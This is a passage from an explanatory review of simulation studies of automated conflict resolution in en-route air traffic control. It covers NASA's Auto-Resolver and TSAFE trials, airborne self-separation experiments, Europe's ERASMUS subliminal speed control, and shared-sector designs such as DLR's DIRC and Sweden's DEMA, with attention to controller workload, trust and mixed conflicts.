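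The number of conflicts is weak evidence for this. If conflicts had grown with the square of the traffic, they would have risen from 390 in the first stage to about 560 in the second, 880 in the third and 1,560 in the fourth. The third stage had fewer than 880, so its total needs no special explanation. The fourth stage's total is unusual because it was less than half the expected number.

A change in the alert rule explains at least some of the shortfall. Gomez and colleagues report that in the first three stages, controllers received an alert if the software predicted a loss of separation in their sector or one involving an aircraft they were controlling. In the fourth stage, they received one only if the predicted loss was in their sector. Comparing the two totals therefore can't show whether controllers caused secondary conflicts in the third stage, though they may well have caused some.

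### Did the traffic grow faster than the help?

Many of the 2,323 conflicts were probably false alerts. Mercer and colleagues later narrowed them to 1,076 that either ended in a loss of separation or led a controller or the software to act. Based on their percentages, about 145 of these occurred in the second stage and 340 in the third. Controllers had more than twice as many conflicts to work on in the third stage, although the traffic threshold had risen by only 23 percent.

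The number of urgent conflicts also rose. In both the second and third stages, the software detected 13 percent of conflicts with three minutes or less remaining, which works out to about 19 in the second stage and 44 in the third. In the fourth stage, the share was only 4 percent.

Data link should have made up for some of this. When a sector was at its threshold, the number of aircraft that needed all their instructions by voice fell from 18 in the first stage to about 13 or 14 in the third. But controllers' average rating of their voice communication load fell only from 3.9 to 3.6, and they also reported a data link load of about 3. Gomez and colleagues think data link may have added to the total communication work, because controllers still had to do much of it themselves.

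In the third stage, half of the conflicts that controllers worked on involved one aircraft with data link and one without. The two types looked different on the display and followed different procedures, which Gomez and colleagues suggest made it hard to settle on a strategy. Controllers did adapt to some extent, moving only the aircraft with data link in 56 percent of these mixed conflicts and only the other one in 38 percent. In the second stage, when they had to give every route and altitude change by voice, they had slightly favoured moving the aircraft without data link.

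Heavier traffic is therefore a plausible cause of the third stage's problems, but the fourth stage had even more traffic and far fewer losses. Heavy traffic must have been a problem only when controllers still had to do much of the work themselves. The experiment can't separate the two effects because the team never tested the third-stage tools with lighter traffic, or the second-stage tools with the third stage's traffic.

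### Were the tools any use without a change in responsibility?

The tools improved steadily over the first three stages, but controllers remained responsible for separating every aircraft. The software took over part of that job only in the fourth stage. Mercer and colleagues wondered whether the third stage would have gone better if responsibility had started to shift to the software earlier.

Controllers' use of Auto-Resolver gives some support to this idea. In *Analysis of Interactive Conflict Resolution Tool Usage in a Mixed Equipage Environment*, Homola, Morey and colleagues found that controllers asked it for help with only 22 percent of the conflicts they were shown in the third stage. Controllers made 354 requests, and in 72 cases the software could not find a solution within its limits. After excluding accidental and repeated requests, Homola and colleagues examined 258 proposed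 solutions and found that controllers had rejected 54 percent of them.

They were more likely to reject a solution that would give them extra work:

| Proposed solution | Rejected |
|---|---|
| Move an aircraft without data link | 74% |
| Move an aircraft with data link | 47% |
| Move an aircraft under another controller | 75% |
| Move an aircraft under their own control | 51% |
| Prevent a loss of separation outside their sector | 67% |
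| Prevent a loss of separation inside their sector | 45% |

Controllers also favored different solutions from those the software proposed. Most of its proposals changed an aircraft's route, while 61 percent of the clearances that resolved conflicts in the third stage changed only altitude. After rejecting a proposal, controllers most often asked for a solution that moved the other aircraft, and next most often switched between a turn and an altitude change.

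Controllers viewed the tool favorably despite the rejections. They rated their confidence in its solutions at 5.5 out of 7, all five ranked it first or second among their preferred tools, and they used it as often in the last run as in the first. Homola and colleagues suggest that they sometimes requested a solution just to see how a new path would fit the traffic. This may have helped them understand the situation, but it also gave them more to read and judge while they were still working out their own plan.

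Gomez and colleagues base their main explanation on this extra work. They describe the third stage as the first that required controllers to treat the software as a partner in making decisions. Controllers instead used it mainly for information and kept working much as they do today, so they still made the decisions but also had to check the software's proposals. Gomez and colleagues also cite laboratory studies by Mica Endsley and David Kaber in which people performed worse at intermediate levels of automation.

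The explanation fits TSAFE better than Auto-Resolver. For urgent conflicts, controllers ranked automatic TSAFE messages most useful, working without help second and TSAFE's advisory headings last. With only a minute or two left, an unfamiliar suggestion may well be worse than none. But for conflicts further ahead, they ranked the third stage's Auto-Resolver, which acted only with their approval, above the automatic version, so they evidently had no general objection to sharing decisions with software.

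The losses of separation do little to settle the question, because controllers had tried Auto-Resolver in only two of the 15 cases. Homola and colleagues found no reason to blame it for either. In one, the alert came less than a minute before the loss. In the other, a departing aircraft climbed into another's path. The controller of a neighbouring sector asked for a solution three times without getting one, and the controller responsible for the sector did not ask. Bad advice therefore did not cause the losses, but Auto-Resolver could not have prevented the 13 in which nobody used it.

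Training may also have been too short. Controllers had one day to learn the third-stage tools before using them in traffic 50 percent heavier than today's. Gomez and colleagues propose introducing the tools when traffic is only 30 or 40 percent heavier, so controllers can get used to them first. They also suggest letting the software resolve some simple conflicts on its own, leaving out the TSAFE advisories until they can be automatic, and equipping 75 percent of aircraft with data link instead of 50 percent.

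Mercer and colleagues propose a bigger change, in which the software would separate the aircraft equipped with data link and the controller would manage the rest. That might help, but the earlier Ames study of mixed traffic tested a similar arrangement, and the controller's aircraft kept coming into conflict with those managed by the software.

Of the three explanations, the combination of heavier traffic and tools that removed too little work seems the most likely. Controllers had the same responsibility in the first stage, with only two losses, so that responsibility can't be enough on its own to cause trouble. It probably became a problem when there were too many aircraft for one person to keep taking responsibility for every conflict.

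### Active and passive controllers

Controllers did more in the fourth stage than its description suggests. Cabrall and colleagues counted 709 route, altitude and speed changes sent by data link. The software sent 288 without a controller's involvement, including 36 TSAFE turns. Controllers apparently sent the other 421, or 59 percent. Of these, 151 went to aircraft not in a predicted conflict, and another 97 dealt with conflicts the software had not yet started to resolve.

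The software could show a conflict ten minutes before the predicted loss of separation but normally did not resolve it until eight minutes remained. Controllers therefore had up to two minutes to resolve it first, and they often did. They were much more active than those who only watched traffic in the laboratory experiments, which may partly explain why they felt so aware of what was happening.

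The five controllers worked in very different ways. The one in sector 38 was the most active. He often sent clearances before the software had begun to look for a solution, and he blocked its messages more often and for longer than most of the other controllers did. He wrote that he didn't always trust the computer's solutions and never liked TSAFE's. He said he had time to resolve one difficult conflict only because he had noticed it before the software did.

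The controller in sector 49 let the software resolve a large share of the conflicts and never rated his workload above 2 out of 6. He said the tools reduced his work or increased his awareness, and he always reported very low time pressure.

Controllers used the blocking command on aircraft 100 times, for an average of 115 seconds each. Some used it because TSAFE could only turn aircraft. When one aircraft was climbing towards another, they thought it simpler and more efficient to stop the climb, so they stepped in before the software could send a turn. Controllers might have intervened less if TSAFE could also change altitudes, even if their general trust in automation stayed the same.

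Cabrall and colleagues count the range of styles as a success, since the same system suited all five controllers and separation was maintained. They can't say how much of the difference in style came from the controllers and how much from their sectors, because no controller switched sectors. Sector 38 was narrow. Aircraft spent the longest in sector 49, and few were climbing or descending there. An active controller might have relaxed in sector 49, and a passive one might have had to intervene more in sector 38.

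How much work a controller left to the software depended on more than the sector. Aircraft took about as long to cross sector 59 as sector 38, but the controller in sector 59 left most of the work to the software, even though he disapproved of some of its decisions. In the third stage, he had asked Auto-Resolver for help with only 6 percent of his conflicts, the lowest rate of the five controllers. He seems to have had little use for the software's suggestions but was willing to let it act. He also shared a room with the controller in sector 49 and may have picked up a more passive style from him. When asked about the system, he wrote that "the hardest part will be to keep the controllers engaged".

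## Joint air and ground simulations: pilots or ground automation

In most of NASA's simulations, software on the ground resolved conflicts and pilots flew the clearances they received. In self-separation, flight crews and their onboard software resolve conflicts without controllers. Researchers in the Netherlands and the United States tested whether crews could do this in heavy traffic, and NASA tried to compare self-separation directly with ground automation.

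### How aircraft keep themselves apart

Each aircraft broadcasts its position, altitude and speed about once a second through a system called ADS-B. Other aircraft receive the broadcasts, and their software predicts conflicts and shows them to the crew on a traffic display.

Hoekstra (2002), in *Free Flight with Airborne Separation Assurance*, describes the version he designed at the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory (NLR). The software assumes that every aircraft will continue in a straight line. If Δx is the other aircraft's position relative to one's own and Δv is its relative velocity, the two will be closest after a time

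t = −(Δx · Δv) / (Δv · Δv)

If they will then be too close, the software finds the shortest shift that would take its own aircraft outside the minima. It divides that distance by the time left to get the change in velocity to advise.

NLR's software looked five minutes ahead, so it would alert the crews of the two airliners converging at 35,000 feet five minutes before they lost separation. The aircraft are due to pass 2.8 miles apart, so the required shift is about 2.2 miles. The software would advise both crews to turn 2 degrees right, and would advise one to speed up by about 17 knots and the other to slow down by the same amount. Each calculation assumes that the other crew will do nothing, so either manoeuvre alone would be enough. Because of the geometry, the manoeuvres move the aircraft in opposite directions, so the crews don't need to talk to each other, and both can stop manoeuvring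 as soon as the conflict disappears.

NASA's Langley centre instead used priority rules, similar to those for pilots flying by sight, to determine which aircraft should give way. In its version, which Wing and colleagues describe, aircraft also broadcast their planned turns and altitude changes, and the software checked for conflicts up to ten minutes ahead. In the example, the south-east-bound airliner has the other on its right, so its crew would get the first alert. The other crew would get one later if the conflict remained. Once alerted, crews had to resolve the conflict without delay. They also had to check any other change of route for conflicts before making it.

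The ground still manages traffic flow. Near a busy airport, it assigns each self-separating aircraft a time to reach the point where controllers take over again.

### NLR's free-flight trials

NLR began its study in 1997 with NASA and the Dutch aviation authority. Computer simulations suggested that if aircraft over Western Europe flew direct routes, each would encounter only about one conflict an hour. That was too few for a useful test, so the researchers tripled the traffic and raised the rate to nine an hour.

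Eighteen airline pilots flew these conditions in a flight simulator. Their mental effort ratings in the last sessions averaged about 27 on a scale from 0 to 150, the same as Hoekstra had seen in earlier experiments with pilots cruising under ordinary air traffic control. They rated the concept above "acceptable" even in triple traffic. The first crew to leave the simulator reportedly asked, "what if it gets busy?" A crew only has to watch for conflicts with its own aircraft, while a controller has to watch every pair of aircraft in the sector.

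The system was weakest when aircraft turned or levelled off. The software had no information about other crews' plans, so these manoeuvres caused alerts at short notice, and pilots used the radio to ask what others intended. NLR added coloured bands to the display to mark headings, speeds and climb rates that would cause a conflict, and introduced a rule against choosing them. In a second trial, pilots were more aware of the traffic and could often prevent alerts.

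The second trial also included controllers, who separated the aircraft that lacked the new equipment. NLR compared three ways of sharing the sky:

- Self-separating aircraft had the higher altitudes to themselves.
- Controlled aircraft stayed on airways, and self-separating aircraft could leave the airways and cross them when clear.
- Both kinds flew direct in the same airspace. The controllers' software looked eight minutes ahead, so that they could move their aircraft before a self-separating crew received an alert.

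Pilots reported the least workload in the fully mixed airspace, although the difference was not statistically significant (p < 0.097). Controllers reported the most workload there. Crews had the right of way, which made their job easier because controllers had to resolve the conflicts between the two groups of aircraft.

Hoekstra fairly concluded that the trials could not refute the feasibility of free flight in upper airspace. He also claimed that free flight could handle more traffic than any centrally organised system, noting that controllers in the same simulation gave up when traffic exceeded twice the current level. But those controllers resolved conflicts themselves, so the comparison shows the limits of a person working alone. It does not show that self-separation would outperform ground software such as Auto-Resolver, which can also resolve many conflicts at once.

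### NASA's mixed-operations trials, 2002 to 2004

NASA developed its own concept for mixed traffic, called Distributed Air/Ground Traffic Management. It tested parts of the concept at Ames in 2002 and ran a joint Ames and Langley experiment in 2004, which Richard Barhydt and Parimal Kopardekar reported in 2005. Self-separating crews had to keep clear of controlled aircraft as well as each other, the reverse of NLR's fully mixed arrangement.

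Airline pilots and controllers worked 16 scenarios based on airspace around Dallas–Fort Worth. In one condition, controllers separated all the aircraft at the lowest traffic level. In the other three, controlled and self-separating aircraft shared the airspace at increasing levels of traffic.

Controllers reported less workload in mixed traffic, even when there were more aircraft, presumably because they did not have to separate all of them. Losses of separation involving the participating pilots did not appear to increase with traffic, and Barhydt and Kopardekar attributed them mainly to software errors and lapses in procedure. But controllers worried about short-notice conflicts between self-separating and controlled aircraft. A controller who saw one could not be sure that the self-separating crew would act in time, and might make the conflict worse by moving the controlled aircraft.

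### The same traffic under two systems

In early 2010, Ames and Langley ran simulations to compare the two approaches when each handled all the traffic. Controllers at Ames supervised ground automation, while pilots at Langley separated their own aircraft. *A Controller-in-the-Loop Simulation of Ground-Based Automated Separation Assurance* (Homola, Prevot and colleagues, 2010) describes the Ames half in more detail. The controllers did these runs in the mornings, before the three-hour afternoon runs.

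Both laboratories simulated the same region of high-altitude airspace over Kansas City and Indianapolis, at 1.5 and 2 times a nominal current traffic density. Their scenarios began with the same aircraft, positions, flight plans and winds. The researchers adjusted the simulated aircraft at Ames to descend like those at Langley. In some runs, aircraft also had to meet scheduled arrival times.

The traffic diverged as soon as someone changed an aircraft's path, so the laboratories could not compare individual conflicts. They instead compared totals for a matched set of conflicts, those involving aircraft flown by Langley's pilots within the four sectors staffed by Ames's controllers. The table's conflict and loss figures cover only this set, and all its results come from the 30-minute runs.

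| | Ground automation, Ames | Self-separation, Langley |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the resolution | Software within set limits, otherwise controller | Pilot, from the software's options |
| Participants | 10 controllers and supervisors | 48 pilots, of whom 46 counted |
| Runs | 16 | 32 |
| Conflicts detected | 92 | 319 |
| Average warning before the predicted loss | 7.5 to 8.5 minutes | 6.7 to 7.2 minutes |
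| Average time left once resolved | 6.3 to 8.2 minutes | 5.7 to 6.3 minutes |
| Average extra distance flown | 3.8 nautical miles | 2.3 nautical miles |
| Median arrival-time error | 3 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Losses of separation | 0 | 6 |

Langley's software detected more conflicts per run partly because it added larger safety margins around climbing and descending aircraft. In about half of the conflicts it detected, the software predicted more than 1,000 feet of vertical separation.

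Separate 15-minute runs tested how each system handled a sudden change of plan, in which arriving aircraft received new times that required a delay of four to six minutes. At the end of these runs, 89 of 240 flights at Ames were still due to arrive more than two minutes early because the controllers had not yet dealt with them. At Langley, each pilot had only one aircraft to replan, and flights were closer to schedule on average. This supports the claim that self-separation spreads the work better, but the advantage may not have mattered much, because all but two of the aircraft still waiting at Ames were at least 25 minutes from the point where they had to be on time.

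### Why "no substantial differences" does not mean equivalence

Wing and colleagues found "no substantial differences in performance or operator acceptability" where they could make comparisons. To show that two systems are equivalent, researchers have to decide how large a difference would matter and collect enough data to rule it out. The 2010 experiments aimed only to learn how to produce comparable results in two laboratories. Their statistical tests compared conditions within each laboratory, not between Ames and Langley.

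The matched set is too small to show reliably how often aircraft lost separation. It contains no losses at Ames, but Homola and colleagues, who counted every aircraft in the four sectors, report 20 in the same 30-minute runs, 18 of them at twice the traffic. Their averages imply about 1,370 conflicts, or one loss for every 68. At that rate, a set of 92 conflicts would contain no losses about a quarter of the time.

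The matched set was probably also easier than the rest. At Ames, TSAFE's urgent turns made up 4 of the 98 resolutions in that set, but between 12 and 24 percent of resolutions across all the traffic. Many of the difficult conflicts at Ames involved departures from St Louis climbing steeply into other traffic. Langley's pilots flew none of these departures, because they flew only aircraft bound for nearby airports.

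The six losses at Langley don't prove that self-separation was worse, either. Langley had twice as many runs, so even if losses had been equally likely in every run, all six would have occurred there about 9 percent of the time. Faults in the simulation also contributed to five of them. Pilots had four more losses outside the four sectors. Of the ten losses, Wing and colleagues blamed software alone for five, software and pilot error together for four, and pilot error alone for one, in which an overloaded pilot descended into the conflict.

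All ten losses of separation and nearly all the pilots' conflicts involved background aircraft flown by simpler software. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how two human crews would resolve a conflict with each other. Each pilot also flew alone, without the colleague who would normally check a manoeuvre.

The participants' opinions are just as hard to compare. Controllers judged the operation unsafe in 22 percent of their ratings after the 30-minute runs, and pilots said safety had been compromised in 11 percent of theirs. These percentages aren't equivalent, because each controller was judging a whole sector and each pilot only one flight. The 12 pilots in each run filed 39 such reports over 32 runs, an average of more than one per run. The two groups also rated their workload on different scales.

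A more serious problem with using the results to choose between air and ground is that any difference between the two systems could come from the software's location or from its level of authority. At Langley, a person approved every resolution (about C3 on SESAR's decision scale), whereas at Ames the software sent most of them by itself (C4). Controllers at Ames also could not stop TSAFE's messages, and one said that controller and automation "fought against each other at times". A version with an override might have performed differently.

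### Self-separating aircraft in the 2012 trials

Only eight aircraft in NASA's 2012 experiment separated themselves, which helps explain why they had so little effect on the ground system. The test was mild because these aircraft were spread over five busy sectors, so a controller would rarely have had to work around more than a few.

In the pilots' half of the study, which was more demanding, researchers arranged conflicts with ground-controlled aircraft. Self-separating crews prevented a loss of separation whenever the software detected the conflict more than one minute ahead, but pilots still wanted at least five minutes' notice. They also wanted to know the planned routes of all aircraft, and with this information they received fewer alerts and had to deviate less often.

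### The case for each arrangement

The best argument for self-separation is redundancy. In NLR's simulations, turning off conflict detection on one aircraft caused no danger because the other aircraft resolved the conflict. Hoekstra pointed out that danger would arise only if the systems failed on two aircraft that were in conflict with each other. A failure at a control centre, by contrast, could affect every aircraft in a sector.

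This argument assumes that the two failures are independent, but both aircraft depend on the same broadcasts. Software played a part in nine losses in the Langley simulation. In six, a background aircraft never detected the conflict, and in four, one broadcast the wrong target altitude. At least one loss must therefore have involved both faults, with a single defective aircraft failing to detect the other and also giving the other's software the wrong altitude. These were accidental faults in the simulator, but real equipment could fail in a similar way.

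Each location also has information that the other lacks. An aircraft's computers have data on its weight, engine performance and autopilot settings, which helps them predict its climb. Ground software has data on clearances that aircraft have not yet carried out, so it can plan around changes that other crews can't see.

Self-separation gives crews more freedom to choose an efficient route or altitude, but Langley's pilots often cruised between the standard altitudes, which exposed them to more conflicts because the other aircraft stayed at the standard ones. A controller handling mixed traffic also finds such choices harder to plan around, much as controllers did with pilots' unannounced deviations in the FAA's Jacksonville experiment. If a self-separating aircraft's equipment failed, the controller might have to take over a flight they had not been following.

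Authority is clear enough when every aircraft separates itself, but less so when a controller and a crew can both resolve the same conflict, because each may wait for the other or they may choose manoeuvres that cancel out. Priority rules can prevent this only if both sides receive the alert in the intended order. Accountability is a separate problem, because the 2010 rules made pilots responsible for separation but not liable for conflicts that the software missed, so somebody else would have to be accountable for those.

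Equipment may be the most practical obstacle. Since 2020, US rules have required aircraft in most busy airspace to broadcast their position, but not to receive other aircraft's broadcasts or send their planned routes. Airlines would have to pay for equipment whose benefits depend partly on how many others install it. NLR's fully mixed airspace gave airlines even less reason to buy it, because unequipped aircraft could fly direct too.

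Ground automation therefore seems better suited to busy airspace with radar, where one system can coordinate aircraft with different equipment. The case for self-separation is stronger over oceans and remote areas, where controllers have less information and keep aircraft much further apart. The trials did not test self-separation in those areas directly, because they concentrated on dense traffic.

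### Where self-separation stands now

Controllers still separate airliners in US en route airspace. Interest in self-separation has shifted towards drones and air taxis, which could become too numerous for controllers to handle individually. In 2022, David Wing and colleagues at NASA proposed "digital flight", flight rules under which operators would use shared data and automation to separate their own aircraft. The FAA's 2023 plan for the first air taxis was more conservative, with pilots on board and mostly existing procedures.

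In August 2025, the FAA went further for small drones, proposing rules for routine flights at or below 400 feet and beyond the operator's sight. Operators would use automated services to keep their planned flights from conflicting, and drones would have to detect and avoid crewed aircraft that broadcast their position. This would take controllers out of most routine separation work, as free flight was meant to do, but it would also leave no role for an onboard pilot, who chose every resolution in the Langley experiment.

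## European simulations: software that shares a sector with the controller

In NASA's automated simulations, controllers could see each conflict on a list and watch the software deal with it. A European project of the late 2000s instead tried software meant to act so early and gently that controllers wouldn't notice. More recent European projects assign some of a sector's flights to the software and the rest to a controller, who can see what the software is doing. None of these trials used live traffic.

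### ERASMUS: speed changes too small to notice

Eurocontrol, the intergovernmental body that coordinates European air traffic management, led the ERASMUS project (2006–2009), and the European Commission paid half the cost. The *ERASMUS Final Report* (2009) describes eight studies, including simulations with controllers from the Aix-en-Provence centre in southern France.

The idea depends on how a small change of speed adds up over time. If an aircraft flying at 560 knots changes its speed by 5 percent for a quarter of an hour, its position changes by

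560 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 7 nautical miles

Ground software would project the traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead and look for pairs of aircraft that would probably need a controller's attention. It would then send one or both a new time for reaching a point on their route. If the pilots accepted, the flight computer would slow the aircraft by up to 6 percent or speed it up by up to 3 percent.

Suppose the software found the two airliners converging at 35,000 feet about 15 minutes before they reached the crossing point. Slowing the second by 12 knots would make them pass 5 miles apart instead of less than 3. The controller would receive no message about it.

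The project called these changes subliminal. Controllers know only roughly where an aircraft will be in 15 minutes, so a change within that margin should not disrupt their plans. *A simulation based study of subliminal control for air traffic management* describes this as turning the controller's uncertainty into an advantage. In the ERASMUS experiments, controllers did not significantly notice speed variations of up to 10 percent.

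This is closest to C6 on SESAR's decision scale, at which software decides without informing the person. The pilot could still refuse, but wasn't responsible for separation. The project insisted that the controller's responsibility and freedom to give clearances would stay the same.

### How much work ERASMUS removed

In one fast-time simulation with 4,031 conflicts, the software resolved 86 percent of them when it updated its calculations every three minutes and 78 percent when it updated them every five. Every aircraft in those runs had the necessary equipment. With half the aircraft equipped, the software resolved only about 40 percent. In 2008, only 14 percent of aircraft had even a basic ability to meet a required arrival time.

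A conflict that the software has resolved may still worry the controller. In the experiments, controllers stopped seeing a risk only when they expected two aircraft to pass at least 15 miles apart, because they allow for errors in their own predictions. The fast-time simulations required much less separation, for example 8 miles. Even if the software slowed one of the two airliners by the full 6 percent and sped up the other by the full 3 percent for 15 minutes, they would pass less than 11 miles apart. The controller would probably keep watching them and might move one anyway. The software therefore removes less of the controller's work than the share of conflicts it resolves would suggest.

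Some of the benefit reached the controllers. In real-time simulations, they gave fewer clearances with ERASMUS running, at both ordinary and increased traffic levels. They also reported less workload in heavy, complex traffic and felt safer. They coped well with 20 percent more traffic. The final report also suggests, based on a projection from the fast-time simulations, that ERASMUS could help controllers handle 70 percent more.

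The project's researchers thought ERASMUS would help because controllers have to keep rechecking pairs of aircraft that might or might not conflict. They expected these doubtful cases to be especially demanding, but their early experiments did not confirm this. They then changed the validation plan to measure workload, clearances and controllers' sense of safety directly. These are better measures of whether the system is useful, but they don't show which part of the traffic the software should concentrate on.

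### The trouble with hidden help

A controller who didn't know ERASMUS's plan could undo it by accident. Once ERASMUS had slowed the second airliner, the controller might offer it a shortcut that saved 3 miles before the crossing, which would cancel the delay and bring back the conflict. The real-time experiments confirmed that controllers' instructions could work against the software's.

Showing the speed changes on the display would help with this but also give controllers more to read. Those asked were split about evenly on whether they wanted the information. In a later exercise using hypothetical 2020 traffic, controllers also worried that if many aircraft were already part of an automatic solution, few would be left for them to move. The ERASMUS project did not settle the question.

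Pilots, unlike controllers, had to know about every change. In a cockpit simulation, they took an average of 104 seconds to notice, read and process a request, which was fast enough for the software's three-minute cycle. They accepted 79 percent of the requests. But they refused 9 of the 22 requests to slow down by more than 3 percent, sometimes because they thought the aircraft could not fly safely at the lower speed. Pilots also disliked being unable to negotiate with the controller, who in the subliminal version would not have known about the request.

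### Giving whole flights to the software

ERASMUS did one small job for every equipped aircraft. Eurocontrol's Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, which handles traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany, has instead been interested in having software do everything for a few aircraft. *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues, 2022), a study from the centre and the Delft University of Technology, is based on that plan.

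Under this plan, software would separate the delegated flights and clear them to their planned exit point and altitude. The controller would handle the other flights as usual and could take back any delegated flight at any time. The controller would also decide which flights to delegate, as the supervisor does in the European ATM Master Plan.

This arrangement is meant to avoid the out-of-the-loop problem, because a controller who still works half the traffic keeps practising every part of the job. The obvious flights to delegate are "basic" ones that need little monitoring or thought. In the 1990s, researchers suggested that controllers could set aside flights that needed no action, but this saved little work because controllers already paid those flights little attention. De Rooij and colleagues conclude that the software must also take some flights that need active control.

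### Why mixed conflicts are the hard case

Delegating flights creates a new kind of problem, the mixed conflict, in which a person controls one aircraft and software controls the other. Simple counting shows how common such pairs could be. Twenty aircraft form 190 pairs, which divide up as follows:

| Flights delegated, out of 20 | Pairs with both flights under the controller | Mixed pairs | Pairs with both flights under the software |
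|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 190 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 105 | 75 | 10 |
| 10 | 45 | 100 | 45 |
| 15 | 10 | 75 | 105 |

Delegating half the flights removes three-quarters of the pairs in which the controller handles both aircraft, but more than half of all pairs then consist of one delegated and one hand-controlled aircraft. Most of these mixed pairs will never come into conflict. In the busiest runs of the earlier Ames study, however, mixed conflicts far outnumbered those between two hand-controlled aircraft.

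Mixed conflicts raise the same coordination problem as conflicts between controlled and self-separating aircraft. If the controller handles the north-east-bound airliner and the software handles the other, both could choose a descent to 33,000 feet at the same moment, and the aircraft would still be in conflict at that level.

These conflicts are also harder for the controller to notice. De Rooij and colleagues watched two Maastricht controllers work for two hours each, and used these observations and earlier research to draw a flow chart of how controllers find conflicts. Controllers compare altitudes first, then directions, and consider speeds only if the first two checks leave doubt. As in passive monitoring, the altitude check is less reliable when the controller hasn't assigned both altitudes.

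An earlier simulation by members of the same team suggests that controllers may lose track of delegated flights altogether. Six controllers could pass individual flights to an automated system and take them back. They accepted the arrangement but chose which flights to delegate in ways the researchers had not expected. They also seemed to pay less attention to a flight after delegating it, as if they had erased it from their picture of the traffic. This saves effort until the flight conflicts with one of their own, when they have to start paying attention to an aircraft they have been ignoring.

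De Rooij and colleagues consider several ways to handle mixed conflicts. The simplest is to make the controller resolve them, either by hand or by delegating the controller's aircraft to the software, which then handles both. This makes it clear who will act, but it returns the hardest work to the controller.

The software could instead propose a solution and carry it out if the controller approves. A more automated version would carry it out unless the controller objects in time. De Rooij and colleagues would require approval for any proposal that moves the controller's own aircraft. They also warn that controllers are reluctant to accept such advice, as NASA found with Auto-Resolver in 2012.

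The most automated option is for the software to steer its aircraft around the controller's. This requires the least from the controller, but it rules out solutions that move the other aircraft, even when they would be more efficient. It also works only if the controller doesn't change the other aircraft's path in the meantime, a weakness ERASMUS also had.

Under all of these options, the controller would remain responsible for every flight in the sector, including the delegated ones. This demands a lot of controllers if delegation works mainly by letting them forget about flights. The flow charts can't show how often this would cause problems, and de Rooij and colleagues planned a further experiment to test the charts and measure the effects.

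### DIRC, the German digital controller

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) reached a similar design while trying to use fewer controllers. European sectors, like American ones, normally have two controllers except at quiet times such as night. Böhm, Meier and colleagues report in *Design and positioning of an HMI for cooperative working* that DLR gave a single controller extra tools and found that one person could handle up to 80 percent of a sector's declared capacity, which is the most traffic that planners normally allow. But the tools added to the workload, so DLR turned to a digital controller that would give instructions to aircraft itself.

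It developed this system, the Digital Interactive Reliable Controller (DIRC), in the LOKI project. Bruder (2024), who led the research, gives the project's dates as April 2022 to March 2026 and lists the German and Austrian air traffic control providers among its partners. DIRC handles the flights it can manage and leaves the others to the human controller. It requests the controller's help with problems it can't solve.

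DLR's main result is that, in simulations, human and digital controllers together handled up to 25 percent more traffic than a sector's defined maximum (*AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit*, 2026). DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* adds that European controllers took part and that they handled the traffic "safely and efficiently".

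Neither announcement gives the number of controllers, their workload, how well they followed DIRC's flights or how many times aircraft lost separation. Neither mentions a test in which DIRC failed. "Up to" suggests 25 percent was the best result rather than the average, and declared capacity is a planning limit that already leaves some margin. NASA's controllers also handled a similar increase in the second stage of the 2012 experiment, but with several losses of separation.

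Without details of the staffing and conditions, DLR's figures can't show how much DIRC contributed. The DIRC result, 125 percent of capacity, is more than 50 percent higher than the 80 percent DLR reported for one person with extra tools, but 80 percent may only have been the busiest traffic in that earlier test. DLR wants DIRC to make single-controller sectors possible, and the result would be more impressive if one controller and DIRC had done the work of two people.

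### What controllers missed while dealing with DIRC

Böhm and colleagues examine in more detail the narrower question of how DIRC should communicate with the controller. They first showed ten experts three designs: one based on electronic flight strips, one with a separate display that copied the radar picture, and one that used speech. They dropped the speech design because the sound disturbed controllers' concentration.

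Four controllers and six experts then tried prototypes of the other two. Each participant looked at a still picture of a traffic situation until a tone sounded. They dealt with a request from DIRC, which took about 19 seconds on average, then looked back at the picture and tried to find what had changed. The table shows how often they succeeded.

| Situation | Flight strip design | Separate display |
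|---|---|---|
| A conflict between aircraft | 100% | 88% |
| An emergency | 44% | 63% |
| A request for a more direct route | 56% | 38% |
| Average | 67% | 63% |

Participants missed about a third of the changes and took nearly 14 seconds to find the others. At 8 miles a minute, an airliner covers more than 4 miles while a controller answers DIRC and then finds the change. The test was too small to choose between the designs, and the three situations involved different kinds of change, so the differences between them may have little to do with DIRC. A controller working real traffic would also know the situation much better than someone looking at a still picture. But the result is a reminder that consulting a digital colleague takes attention away from the radar display. Participants wanted DIRC's messages on the main screen.

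The test also included a simple division by altitude, in which DIRC controlled all flights above 36,500 feet and the human controlled all those below. The human would have controlled both of the converging airliners. This rule prevents most mixed conflicts, because aircraft in level flight on opposite sides of the boundary can't conflict with each other. Mixed conflicts would arise mainly when an aircraft climbed or descended through the boundary. Participants liked the clear division but found it a nuisance in emergencies, when they might need to act quickly on either side.

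An altitude boundary also removes part of the benefit of sharing a sector. The controller works one small sector by hand and supervises the software in another above it. They can't keep control of a difficult flight at 37,000 feet unless the rule allows exceptions, and each exception brings back the mixed pairs.

DLR also had active German and Austrian controllers try a working version of DIRC's interface. Tyburzy, Renkhoff and colleagues (2025) report in *User Centered Interface Design for Human Autonomy Teaming in Air Traffic Control* that the controllers found it easier to use and more supportive than earlier versions. The test measured usability, so it doesn't show how well they would have caught DIRC's mistakes.

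### Which tasks controllers would hand over

In a Swedish study, controllers were much less willing to delegate conflicts than the DIRC design assumes. *Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management* (Lundberg, Klang and colleagues, 2025) describes DEMA, an assistant that researchers at Linköping University developed with Sweden's air traffic control provider. Two controllers tried it individually with simulated traffic and then discussed it in a workshop with other experts.

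In the first situation, DEMA contacted the controller from a neighbouring sector to agree on a route close to the border. The participants thought this could work. In the second, DEMA asked to take over one aircraft and resolve its conflicts with three others. In both situations, DEMA would take a default action if the controller did nothing before a timer ran out.

The participants saw several problems with the second request. The controller was still responsible for the other three aircraft, and any of their pilots could ask for a new route that would invalidate DEMA's solution. The participants did not know how DEMA would respond if that happened. They also worried that if DEMA handled most conflicts and returned only the difficult ones, they would be out of practice when they had to solve them. De Rooij and colleagues expected largely the same difficulties from mixed conflicts, and these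 participants raised them just after encountering one.

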